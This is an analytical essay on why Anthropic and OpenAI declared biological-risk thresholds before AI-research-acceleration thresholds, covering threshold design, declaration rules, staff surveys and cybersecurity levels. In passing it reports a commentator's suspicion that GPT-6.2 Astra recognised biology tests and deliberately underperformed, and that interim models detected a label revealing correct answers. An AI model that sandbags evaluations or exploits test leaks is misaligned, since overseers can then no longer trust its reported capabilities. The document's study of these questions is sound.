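The models were closer to the threshold than the August statement in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) suggested. METR had access to a private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. This was just under 2, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reported that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned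 towards thinking that they had not.

In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic admitted that this had already occurred. Test scores can reveal an acceleration only after the new models exist, and by then the research that produced them is finished. If Anthropic had waited for several models to confirm a doubling, its safeguards would have come after the work they were supposed to cover, which is a good reason to declare that a threshold has been reached based on a forecast.

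The declaration is also hard to check because Anthropic did not disclose in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of what was redacted. McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

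Some outsiders thought Anthropic should have gone further and applied the threshold to its newest model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argued that the company could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold only days after METR had estimated a factor of 1.9, possibly as high as 3. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 was a variant of the previous model, but Mowshowitz considered the two reasonably close in ability. His objection is persuasive against confidently ruling out that Mythos 5.2 had reached the threshold, but Anthropic had described its own assessment as uncertain, and METR's range also includes factors well below 2.

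## Would the order hold if the two thresholds demanded the same level of ability?

On 17 November, a week after Anthropic's declaration, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) placed the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at High for AI Self-improvement. It was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

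Both companies declared a biological risk level before an AI research level, Anthropic by almost eighteen months and OpenAI by sixteen. The gaps are similar even though the companies' research thresholds are quite different. But dates alone can't show whether models became good at biology sooner or whether the biological thresholds were easier to reach.

### A simple model of the order

Suppose that ability in a field starts at zero and grows by r points a year, and that the threshold is at a height of H points. Models then cross the threshold after H/r years. Biology comes first whenever

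H(biology) / r(biology) < H(research) / r(research)

so the order depends on the heights of the thresholds as well as on how fast models improve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability in biology and ability in AI research both start at zero and grow by 10 points a year. If the biological threshold is at 15 and the research threshold is at 40, models cross the biological one after 1.5 years and the research one after 4. If the developer swaps the two thresholds, models cross the research one first. The models are always equally good at both subjects, so the order depends only on which threshold is lower.

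The same dates also fit the opposite explanation, that models really did improve faster at biology. If both thresholds were at 15, and research ability grew by only 3.75 points a year while biological ability still grew by 10, models would again cross the biological threshold after 1.5 years and the research threshold after 4 (15/3.75). Someone who knew only the two dates could not tell these cases apart.

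Models can also reach the higher threshold first if the ability it measures improves fast enough. If research ability grew by 30 points a year, models would reach the research threshold of 40 points after 1.33 years, slightly before they reached the biological threshold of 15.

Biological and research abilities seem to have grown at different rates in the autumn of 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in its biological abilities and no distinct step up. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz noted that scores on the tests for the High threshold in biology had fallen slightly, while the score for speeding up the training of a small language model had jumped. He suspected that the model had recognised the biology tests and performed below its true ability. Another evaluator,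 Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology. But if most of the scores are right, research ability was growing faster at that point, and any lead biology had in 2025 may not have lasted.

### Four ways to match the thresholds

A demand that developers make in one field can be applied to the other to see where models meet it first. The table gives only rough estimates for four such demands because no developer has tested its models this way.

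| The same demand in both fields | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help a novice with known work | Probably met in AI research, doubtful in biology | Probably met in both |
| Help a professional as much as a good colleague would | Met in neither | Met in AI research, by OpenAI's judgement; not shown in biology |
| Do original work at expert level | Met in neither | Not shown in either |
| Do the whole job without a human | Met in neither | Met in neither, but AI research is probably closer |

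### Help for a novice

If OpenAI's wording for High in biology were applied to AI research, it would cover a model that enables someone with a basic technical background to build a known kind of AI system. Nobody would consider that dangerous, which may be why none of the three developers appears to have published a trial of how well beginners do machine learning with and without a model's help.

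Models working alone provide indirect evidence. Claude Opus 4 could make a program for training a small language model run about three times as fast. A beginner who gave the model Anthropic's instructions would have got the same faster program. With the tools of 2021, that person would first have had to learn a good deal of machine learning.

A novice with a model usually can't do everything the model can. In Active Site's trial, novices with models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than those without. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the model's advice by hand and may discover a mistake only days later. In machine learning, the model can run the code, read the error message and try again itself, and the beginner can use the final score to judge the result.

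The inference still has a weakness: Anthropic had supplied both the program and the scoring, and a beginner working alone might choose the wrong data or misread a result. But the threshold requires only meaningful help with known work, which the models of mid-2025 probably provided in machine learning. It is doubtful that they provided it in biology, so the declared order would be reversed.

By the autumn of 2026, the evidence was stronger in both fields. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6 Astra could reproduce AI models for biology from the published papers that describe them. OpenAI reported that a version of Astra without trained refusals reached 83% of the published performance on six tasks, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 69%. A beginner with enough computing power could therefore give Astra a paper and get a model with most of the published performance. In biology, both companies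 treated the novice threshold as reached, though there had still been no laboratory trial of the newer models.

### Help for a professional

OpenAI's High level for AI Self-improvement can be applied to biology in the same way. A model would then reach High if it had the same effect as giving every researcher at a biological institute a very good mid-career assistant, relative to 2024.

In mid-2025, models did not reach this level of ability in either field. In AI research, METR's randomised trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers. In biology, the nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's tests for CBRN-4, the threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes that already have expert teams. Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 for Opus 4 partly because the one expert who put questions to the model did not find that its help to experts would be seriously worrying.

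That rule-out was less certain than it sounds. Anthropic's models scored above the level considered safe on some of the computational biology tasks, partly by recalling information they were supposed to work out. The company also acknowledged that it was hard to say what level of ability should count as dangerous. Still, one person's opinion and a few ambiguous scores don't show that Opus 4 could help a professional biologist as much as an extra colleague would.

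By November 2026, OpenAI considered GPT-6.2 Astra to have reached the High threshold for AI research. The company had rated GPT-6 Astra below High in September, so the model crossed the threshold in a single update. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol remained below it.

OpenAI also has a model for professional biologists, GPT-Rosalind-6, which is for biology and drug development and is available only to approved organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) appeared on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model scored 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0% for the previous version. Its score in medicinal chemistry rose from 28.9% to 49.6%, and its success rate in analysing genomic data rose from 16.7% to 37.7%.

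These gains are large, but they measure what the model does alone, not how much faster a professional works with it. A computational biologist might gain as much as an AI researcher, but a biologist who spends most of the week at the bench would gain less because the model can't do the bench work. On the available evidence, AI research came first in this comparison.

The order depends on how much help the thresholds require. OpenAI gave its old Medium rating in biology, which covered weaker help to experts, about four months before it gave the Medium rating in AI, which covered routine professional programming. A low threshold for professional help therefore favours biology coming first and a high one favours AI research, although the two Medium levels were not equally demanding.

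### Original work at expert level

To check whether a model could help an expert create a new biological threat, OpenAI uses four tests as proxies for the design abilities involved. In each, the model predicts the results of real laboratory experiments on subjects less dangerous than the work that the test stands in for. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four:

| Proxy test for Critical biology | GPT-6 Astra, best result | Indicative threshold |
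|---|---|---|
| Protein performance | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Protein function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Virus–host interaction | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution over time (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra's predecessor did about as well on two of them, scoring marginally higher on protein performance (0.529) and slightly lower on virus–host interaction (0.43). It scored clearly lower on protein function (0.30). Astra had therefore improved little at this kind of biology, though it was much better at cyberattacks and research debugging.

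It is hard to say how far below the thresholds Astra was. Its score on protein performance is 88% of the threshold, but a simple baseline using a small specialised model scores 0.288, and Astra covered only 77% of the distance from that baseline to the threshold (0.240 out of 0.312). On the evolution test, its score looks about a third too high, but the scale is logarithmic. If it uses natural logarithms and an average per mutation, a model at the threshold would typically give the mutations that really occurred about 24 times the probability that Astra gave them (e^3.18).

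OpenAI also described the thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set. It based those for the three newest tests on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a statistical baseline for the evolution test. Astra had also fallen short on two older tests that OpenAI was retiring. In one of these, a label in the test environment showed how many of the answers were correct, and some interim versions of the model had detected this.

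Other evidence supports this. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards could come up with new threats from open-ended prompts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. Anthropic likewise ruled out CB-2, its later threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That finding isn't directly comparable with its 2025 decision to rule out CBRN-4, because Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold in 2026.

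Models can do some original biology when the goal is clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test. Designing a protein to fit a given target is also a narrower task than deciding what is worth designing.

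The corresponding ability in AI research is that of a research scientist who produces new methods. OpenAI did not place any model at its Critical level, which a model would reach if it were a superhuman research scientist. Astra did well on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI cautioned that the test did not show that Astra could design or run the training of a frontier model.

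AI models had not clearly reached this level of ability in either field by late 2026, so comparing the matched thresholds does not show which would be reached first. It does show that the 2025 order, with biology before AI research, applied only to the lower biological threshold. If developers had published no biological threshold except the one for novel weapons, they would have declared an AI research level first.

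### Full automation

OpenAI's Critical level for biology and Anthropic's AI R&D-4 both already include full automation. No mid-2025 model came close to full automation in either field.

The evidence from 2026 is more advanced for AI research because the tests are real, though small, experiments. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model being tested gets an untuned language model, one processor and five hours. It has to choose the training data and method, run the training, and use the results to decide what to try next. The score measures how close the resulting model comes to a professionally tuned version of the same language model.

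The closest biological test was an exploratory simulation by Sequitur Research, and Turner quotes OpenAI's description of it. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. It operated simulated instruments, had to recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and received no guidance after the start. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

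AI research is probably closer to full automation than biology because most of the work happens on computers that a model can already use, whereas biology also needs robots or people to handle materials. The remaining obstacle in AI research could still prove larger than the one in biology. Companies can't test every idea at full scale, and a model that runs small experiments well may be poor at deciding which large experiment is worth the money.

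### No common unit

These comparisons all face the objection that ability in biology and ability in AI research have no common unit. Without one, it is unclear what it means for two thresholds to be equally high, and the order may depend on which levels are treated as equal.

In one case of the simple model, both abilities grow by 10 points a year, and the thresholds are 15 for biology and 40 for research. If research ability is instead measured in larger units, so that each old point is worth 0.375 of a new one, the research threshold falls to 15 and research ability grows by 3.75 points a year. These are the numbers from the case in which the thresholds were equal and models improved faster at biology, yet nothing about the models has changed. Unless something fixes the size of a research point relative to a biology point, the capability-order and threshold-placement explanations can be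 two descriptions of the same facts.

A model's rank among human experts could serve as a common unit for comparing the two thresholds. OpenAI already uses it in three of its four tests for High in biology, where the indicative threshold is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78% on the virology questions, well above that expert's 31%.

OpenAI's test with research bugs has no such ranking. The company's researchers had already solved every bug in the set, so as a group they would score 100%. Astra's 78.05% on the bugs therefore looks worse against the human result than its 55.78% in virology does, mainly because of how the two tests were designed. The rankings in biology are also rough. For one test, OpenAI calculated the percentile from only 12 experts, so the top two or three largely determined it.

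Where a model ranks among experts in biology can depend on how the developer scores the questions the model refuses to answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. On a multiple-choice test about biological threats, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra scored 63.3%, both below the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI corrects for refusals by counting them as right answers, which raises GPT-Rosalind-6 to 85.0% and Astra to 90.0%, both above the threshold.

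METR's time horizon measures tasks by human working time, which works best for tasks that people do entirely on a computer. In a laboratory, cells may grow for days while nobody does anything, so a project of several weeks may involve much less work. Working time also doesn't account for what a person had to learn beforehand. A virologist may answer a question in ten minutes thanks to ten years of experience, while a routine programming job takes a beginner all day.

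The unit is unreliable even within AI research. Anthropic equated a fourfold speed-up of its training program with four to eight hours of expert work. OpenAI's similar test scores the share of training time that the model saves, so a fourfold speed-up would score 75%, above the best human solution's 72.38%. Because the programs and starting points differ, the same speed-up can represent a day's work in one test and exceed the best human solution in the other.

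The remaining candidate is uplift, the improvement that a person gains from the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success in biology from 1% to 3%, and a researcher's chance of completing an AI project from 60% to 82%. There are three common ways to measure the gain:

| Measure of uplift | Novice in biology | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | 3.0 | 1.37 |
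| Difference in percentage points | 2 | 22 |
| Ratio of the odds of success | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The novice gained more when measured by the ratio, the researcher gained more when measured by the difference, and they gained about the same when measured by the odds. The ratio is also biased because a researcher who already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.67. A developer that required a doubling in both fields would therefore have set an impossible threshold for AI research.

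The objection rules out any claim that models were, say, twice as good at biology as at AI research. It does less damage to the four matches, because they compare kinds of work rather than add up points. A person can judge whether a model did a whole job without help in each field, even if nobody can say whether the two jobs were equally difficult. But the matches still depend on judgement. Someone who thought a junior AI researcher's job was much harder than a junior biologist's would want a lower bar for AI research, and could get a different order.

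### Written procedures and research judgement

The best argument for the capability-order explanation is that language models learn mostly from text, and scientists have written a great deal about known biological threats and laboratory methods. Much of the knowledge needed for frontier AI research stays inside companies. The hardest part of that research may be deciding which of many plausible experiments to run with limited computing power, which people learn from experience and seldom write down.

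If this is right, biology would come first under any fair comparison of the work that matters in each field. Models would become useful first where the answers are already in books and papers, and only later where the work requires judgement. The 2025 scores fit this pattern. Models outscored most virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialties, while Opus 4 completed software tasks that take people about 100 minutes only half the time.

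However, the argument compares known work in biology with new work in AI research. Machine learning also has written procedures, which are often more complete than those in biology because researchers publish code with their papers. Astra's success at reproducing AI models from papers fits the idea that known work becomes easy for models in both fields.

Biology also needs judgement. OpenAI has begun to test this with 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads a hypothesis and estimates how likely the experiment is to support it, an ability that could help a researcher decide what to test. The two pandemic experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at coming up with ideas, another part of the same job. If models develop judgement late in both fields, they will also be late to reach any threshold that requires it. In 2025, the AI research thresholds required judgement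 to some degree, while the lower biological thresholds did not.

Results on two of OpenAI's biology tests also fit badly with the idea that written knowledge gave models their lead. One test has questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. Astra scored 45.37% on it with refusals counted as successes, below the expert threshold of 54%. The other test uses procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that are not available online. Astra scored 63.46% on that one, far above the expert threshold of 36.4%. If models did well mainly where the answers were in print, Astra should have done better relative to experts on the first test than on the second. This is only a hint, because the tests used different questions and small groups of experts (19 and 12). OpenAI also thinks models may soon score too high on the second test for it to be useful.

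To test part of this argument, researchers could ask beginners to reproduce a published machine-learning result, giving half of them mid-2025 models and the other half only the internet, as Active Site did for laboratory work. If the people with models did far better, models would already have been more useful to novices in AI research than in biology when the companies declared biology first. If they did no better, the case for a reversed order among novices would fail, because it relies on what models can do alone.

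## How much of the order comes from precaution and incentives?

A developer might declare only one of two thresholds even if both were equally hard to reach and its model were equally close to each. Developers rarely know for certain whether a model has reached a threshold, so they have to decide how much doubt to accept when treating it as below the threshold. According to the declaration-rule explanation, they accepted less doubt in biology than in AI research.

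### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that its model has reached a threshold. If it declares and the model has not reached the threshold, the false alarm costs F, which covers unnecessary safeguards, blocked questions and staff time. If it stays silent and the model has reached the threshold, the miss costs M. The expected cost of declaring is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of staying silent is pM. Declaring is cheaper when

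p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm in both fields, while a miss does 9 units in biology but only 1 in AI research. To minimize expected harm, the developer should declare the biological threshold reached if the probability is above 10%, but the research threshold only if it is above 50%. If it puts both probabilities at 30%, it will declare only the biological threshold, even though it considers the model equally likely to have reached either one.

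An outsider who knew these cut-offs would learn little from the two decisions. The biological probability must be above 10% and the research probability below 50%, but they could be 12% and 45%, in which case the developer would have declared the less likely of the two.

Failing to recognize that a model has reached a dangerous level in biology could plausibly do great harm, whereas recognizing OpenAI's High level for AI research a few months late might do little. But developers have the same reason to be very cautious at the higher research thresholds. OpenAI warned that a model at its Critical level could create new risks faster than the company's oversight could identify them.

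Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that by the time OpenAI had confirmed the sustained fivefold acceleration in its test for Critical, it would be far too late to act. In his view, a threshold that high makes sense only if the developer acts when it thinks it might reach that level.

### Protecting a model before testing it

After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply safeguards to its next top model before knowing whether they were needed. It said it wanted to be ready before they became necessary, and to start early because it expected to have to improve them through use. It also found that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold, so waiting for a clear answer could have delayed a release.

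The wish to start early lowers the cut-off, because the company gains practice even from a false alarm. If the practice is worth B, the developer should declare when

p > (F − B) / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a missed capability causes a loss of 9. The developer should then declare the level when the probability that the model has reached it is above 10%. If the practice gained from declaring is a benefit of 0.5, the cut-off falls to 5%. If that benefit equals the loss from a false alarm, the developer should declare however small the probability is.

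Anthropic's use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 is therefore weaker evidence of danger than if the company had decided only after seeing the test results. The results still mattered. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before, and the company used its tests to keep the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic also practised for its AI research threshold, though this attracted less attention. Its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) examined the risk that Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe by taking harmful actions of its own. Anthropic had placed Opus 4 below the research threshold, so its policy didn't require the report, but the company wrote it and asked METR to review it as a trial of outside accountability.

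By November 2025, Anthropic believed that this report would satisfy the AI R&D-4 requirement for a written case about misalignment. Opus 4 already had ASL-3 security, the only other safeguard that AI R&D-4 required. On Anthropic's view, the model therefore had all the safeguards that AI R&D-4 required, but Anthropic had not declared that the model had reached that threshold.

### One rule, two kinds of evidence

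Anthropic's 2025 policy applied the same precautionary rule to every threshold, so on paper it required the same evidence for biology and AI research. In a footnote, the company acknowledged that it might have to apply the rule for a substantial period before models were demonstrably close to a threshold.

To clear a model, Anthropic had to identify the main threats, run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, and informally forecast how much later improvements would raise the results. It also had to show that researchers with resources like those of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful help from the model. This last condition suits biology better than AI research, because automated AI research doesn't need an attacker.

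OpenAI's rules for deciding whether a model had reached a threshold left more to judgement. Its Safety Advisory Group could decide that a model had or had not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. The rules did not require the group to treat a threshold as crossed when it was unsure, so OpenAI went beyond them when it declared a model High in biology without definitive evidence.

Anthropic treated similar test results differently in the two fields. In the 2025 planning trial, Opus 4 stayed within the limit Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company still declared the biological threshold as a precaution. In February 2026, Anthropic ruled out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the model exceeded most of the marks the company had set for ruling it out.

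This contrast is the best evidence for the declaration-rule explanation, but it is not conclusive. Opus 4 had exceeded other biological marks, and the research tests covered only short, well-defined tasks. A model could pass all of them and still be unable to do a junior researcher's job for several weeks. Anthropic stressed that AI R&D-4 was "a very high threshold" and required much more than doing most of a beginner's short tasks.

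Anthropic also used different sources of evidence for the two risks. In biology, it compared models with experts and hired outsiders to design trials, grade answers and question the models. More than a dozen outside experts tested Opus 4.6, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week on it. In AI research, Anthropic relied on tasks its own staff had built and on their opinions of the model. It thought measuring the model's effect on real work inside the company might be cheaper and more accurate than building a representative set of tests.

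The biology thresholds still depended on judgement, even with advice from outside experts. In one trial, PhD-level scientists wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders checked it for 18 kinds of critical failure. Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important sign of rising ability. After consulting experts, it lowered the mark to 1.8, which made the dangerous level harder to reach. People who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, well above both marks. People who used Claude Mythos Preview later averaged 4.3, which would have met the old mark but not the new one, if Anthropic scored the trials in the same way.

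That trial concerned CBRN-4, the higher biological threshold. Anthropic ruled it out for Opus 4.6 despite what it called a substantial degree of uncertainty. In June 2026, *Claude Fable 5*, a system card that also covers Claude Mythos 5, called the finding that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons a "much less clear judgment" than before. So when in doubt, Anthropic was quick to declare only the lower biological threshold, for which it had already prepared the safeguards.

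### Asking the staff

Anthropic already included a staff survey in its research tests of Opus 4. The surveys became more important as models outgrew the other tests:

| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 18, mostly among the heaviest users | 16, from a wider range of jobs |
| Question | Can it completely automate a junior researcher? | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with better tools and over 50% probability? |
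| Mark for ruling out | Under half say yes, and the median gain in productivity is below threefold | None set in advance |
| First answers | No one said yes | 11 said unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| Reported result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |
| Median gain in productivity | 100%, or twofold | 100%, or twofold |
| Stated confidence | Ruling out "increasingly difficult" | "More tenuous than for any previous model" |
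| Step taken | Promised sabotage reports for clearly more capable models | Published a sabotage report |

Anthropic contacted the five people who had given positive answers about Opus 4.6, and afterward none of the answers remained positive. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. According to Anthropic, each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reconsidering. Anthropic reported no similar follow-up with the 11 people who had answered "unlikely", though some of them might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds.

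The follow-up would not have changed the result under the rule Anthropic had used three months earlier, because five out of 16 is less than half and the median gain was below threefold. But Anthropic had dropped that rule. It had also stopped choosing mainly heavy users, because their work may be unusually easy to automate. The wider group gave lower estimates of the average gain, 152% compared with 220%, so the new sample may also have made the model easier to rule out.

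The wording of the second survey made a larger difference. A researcher who thought there was a 30% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior colleague should have answered no, because a yes required a probability above 50%. If all 16 researchers had thought this, the result would still have been 0 of 16. The 50% cut-off is the same as in the example where both errors are equally bad, whereas Anthropic's policy required the company to show that models were "unlikely" to reach a threshold. However, the question was cautious in one respect, because it counted three months of improvements that had not yet been made.

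Even if all 16 participants had clearly answered no and Anthropic had chosen them at random, about one in six of its technical staff could still have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's conclusion about the model's ability, and therefore about the risk, rested primarily on this survey.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of a staff survey when its usual methods no longer worked. He agreed with another commentator, Peter Wildeford, that the company's justification was flimsy. He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 and that other companies' systems were worse. In the second part of *Claude Opus 4.6*, he warned that the process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

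Anthropic's description of Opus 4.6 was hard to reconcile with firmly ruling out that the model had reached the threshold. The company described a "gray zone" in which the margin to the threshold was unclear, and wrote that models in the near future could cross it with high probability. It compared its decision to write a sabotage report with its precautionary use of ASL-3 for Opus 4. The resulting report put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) then examined Anthropic's argument using material that the company had not made public.

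Anthropic took essentially the same precaution for AI research in February 2026 as it had for biology in May 2025. Both times, it applied the safeguards without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. It announced that it could not rule out the biology threshold, whereas for AI research it announced that the model had not crossed the threshold and that it was difficult to be confident about this.

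If Anthropic had described the two cases in the same way, it would have declared AI R&D-4 in February 2026, or perhaps in November 2025 with Opus 4.5. That would have been six to nine months after the biological declaration instead of almost eighteen. Biology would still have come first, because Anthropic's case that Opus 4 had not reached the research threshold was much stronger in May 2025. The rule for declaring therefore explains a good part of Anthropic's delay but probably not the order.

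Precaution explains less of the delay at OpenAI, judging by what the company has published. If OpenAI had applied its biological standard to AI research, it could have declared High there in September 2026, which would have shortened the sixteen-month gap by only about ten weeks.

After February 2026, Anthropic became more confident again that its models were below its AI research threshold, even though the models had improved. In July, it wrote in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. By then, Anthropic had replaced AI R&D-4 with a threshold that concerned its whole research staff. A model had to do far more to cross the new threshold, so it was easier to rule out for Opus 5 than AI R&D-4 had been for Opus 4.6.

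### What each declaration costs

The simplest cynical explanation is that research declarations were expensive, so developers avoided them. This does not fit the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had attached to their lower research thresholds in 2025:

| Threshold | Safeguards required | What a company with the biological safeguards would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | ASL-3 security and protection against misuse | Nothing |
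| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment | The written case |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case | Protection against theft by states |
| OpenAI, biology, High | High-standard security and protection against misuse | Nothing |
| OpenAI, AI Self-improvement, High | High-standard security | Nothing |
| OpenAI, Critical, in either field | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | The halt and the new safeguards |

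Declaring the biological risk level was more burdensome than declaring the AI research level. Anthropic expected that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. The company also had to run its classifiers and check which organisations it could trust with exemptions, although the classifiers added only a moderate amount of computing in early tests.

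Once the company had done this, a declaration under AI R&D-4 would have required only a written argument, and customers would not have noticed any new restrictions. OpenAI would not have had to add any safeguards for High in AI research. This light burden should have encouraged both companies to declare early, unless they thought that a miss would do little harm too. The cut-off in the formula depends only on the ratio of the burden to the harm, so a threshold that brings few safeguards can still have a cut-off of 50% if the harm from missing it seems equally small.

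Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI required too little of itself once a model reached the research threshold. Under its framework, the company could sell access to a model rated High for AI Self-improvement without first showing that it had guarded against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI required such safeguards only for cybersecurity, though it listed a report on misalignment as a possible response if a High model could also carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI gained little by delaying the declaration, and an earlier one would not have protected the public much.

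A false alarm would have had much heavier consequences at the higher thresholds. OpenAI would have had to stop developing the model, and Anthropic would have had to defend its weights against governments. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 standards too, and it had not yet worked out what those would involve. It responded to doubts about AI R&D-4 by writing the report that the threshold required, but responded to doubts about CBRN-4 by promising more research and leaving Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. The heavier requirements of CBRN-4 may explain this difference, although Anthropic said that it believed the model was below both thresholds.

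### Do developers gain from declaring one and not the other?

Critics suspect that developers are cautious when it serves their interests. Mowshowitz wrote that every precaution in OpenAI's framework was "good business sense", and he saw no sign that the company was accepting a commercial loss for safety. He also asked why OpenAI measured research progress from 2024. He thought the company would already have been very close to the High level in April 2025 if it had used a 2021 baseline.

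Developers could gain from declaring biological risk levels first. A biological declaration can make a company look careful and its model look powerful, while the accompanying filters affect few paying customers. A research declaration might convince governments that AI development was getting out of control and lead them to restrict the companies' main business. This account of the companies' motives is conjecture. Anthropic and OpenAI also publicised how much research their models were doing, and a company that wanted to hide this ability would be unlikely to announce that it had built an automated research intern. It might, however, want to advertise the ability without accepting the obligations that come with a threshold.

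Anthropic replies that it took precautions without waiting to settle whether a model had reached AI R&D-4. It promised to write sabotage reports for later models, which let it follow its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". The promise also removed most of the practical benefit of denying that a model had reached the threshold, because Anthropic would have to write the reports either way. The company also published the five awkward survey answers, which it could have left out.

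The promise gave Anthropic less reason to make its research evaluations convincing, because it no longer expected its compliance to depend on them. A commenter on an internet forum agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but relied heavily on other evidence, such as METR's time horizons and the model's similarity to earlier ones. The commenter would have been much less sure from Anthropic's system card alone.

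Competition gives developers a reason to delay any costly safeguard. Both companies' 2025 policies let them weaken their protections if a rival reached a dangerous level without comparable ones, as long as they acknowledged it publicly. But these clauses applied to biology as well as AI research, so they can't explain why the companies declared biological risk levels first.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares may have changed its incentives in the autumn of 2026. It declared its research threshold in a document for investors, and companies can face legal action for leaving important risks out of such documents. Silence would have become riskier for Anthropic itself, which lowers the cut-off in the formula. Any effect on the date is also conjecture. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which was a good reason to declare even without a share sale.

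## What does cybersecurity show about the two explanations?

OpenAI's framework also covers cyberattacks, and its cyber thresholds do not concern beginners. OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest level for cybersecurity eleven weeks before it declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its lower level for AI research. That order would be surprising if AI research came after biology only because the biological test was easy, since the cybersecurity test was demanding and AI research came after it too.

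### What the two cyber levels require

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, meaning systems with reasonably strong defences, or by automating the work of finding software flaws that matter in practice and using them to break into systems.

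A model reaches the Critical level if, "without human intervention", it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can invent a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a goal.

The High and Critical levels in cybersecurity are both mainly about automation, so they are closer to replacing people than the High levels in biology and AI research. High in biology requires a model to give a novice meaningful help, and High in AI research requires it to have the effect of a good assistant. At Critical in cybersecurity, a model would do work without human help that few security specialists can do.

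In biology, the choice of baseline year favoured an early declaration. Neither cyber level names a baseline year, so no such choice can have affected the date of declaration. OpenAI also defined Critical in almost the same words in September 2026 as in April 2025, so it had not made the definition easier to meet as its models improved.

### From High to Critical in seven months

| Date | Model | OpenAI's new declaration |
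|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity |
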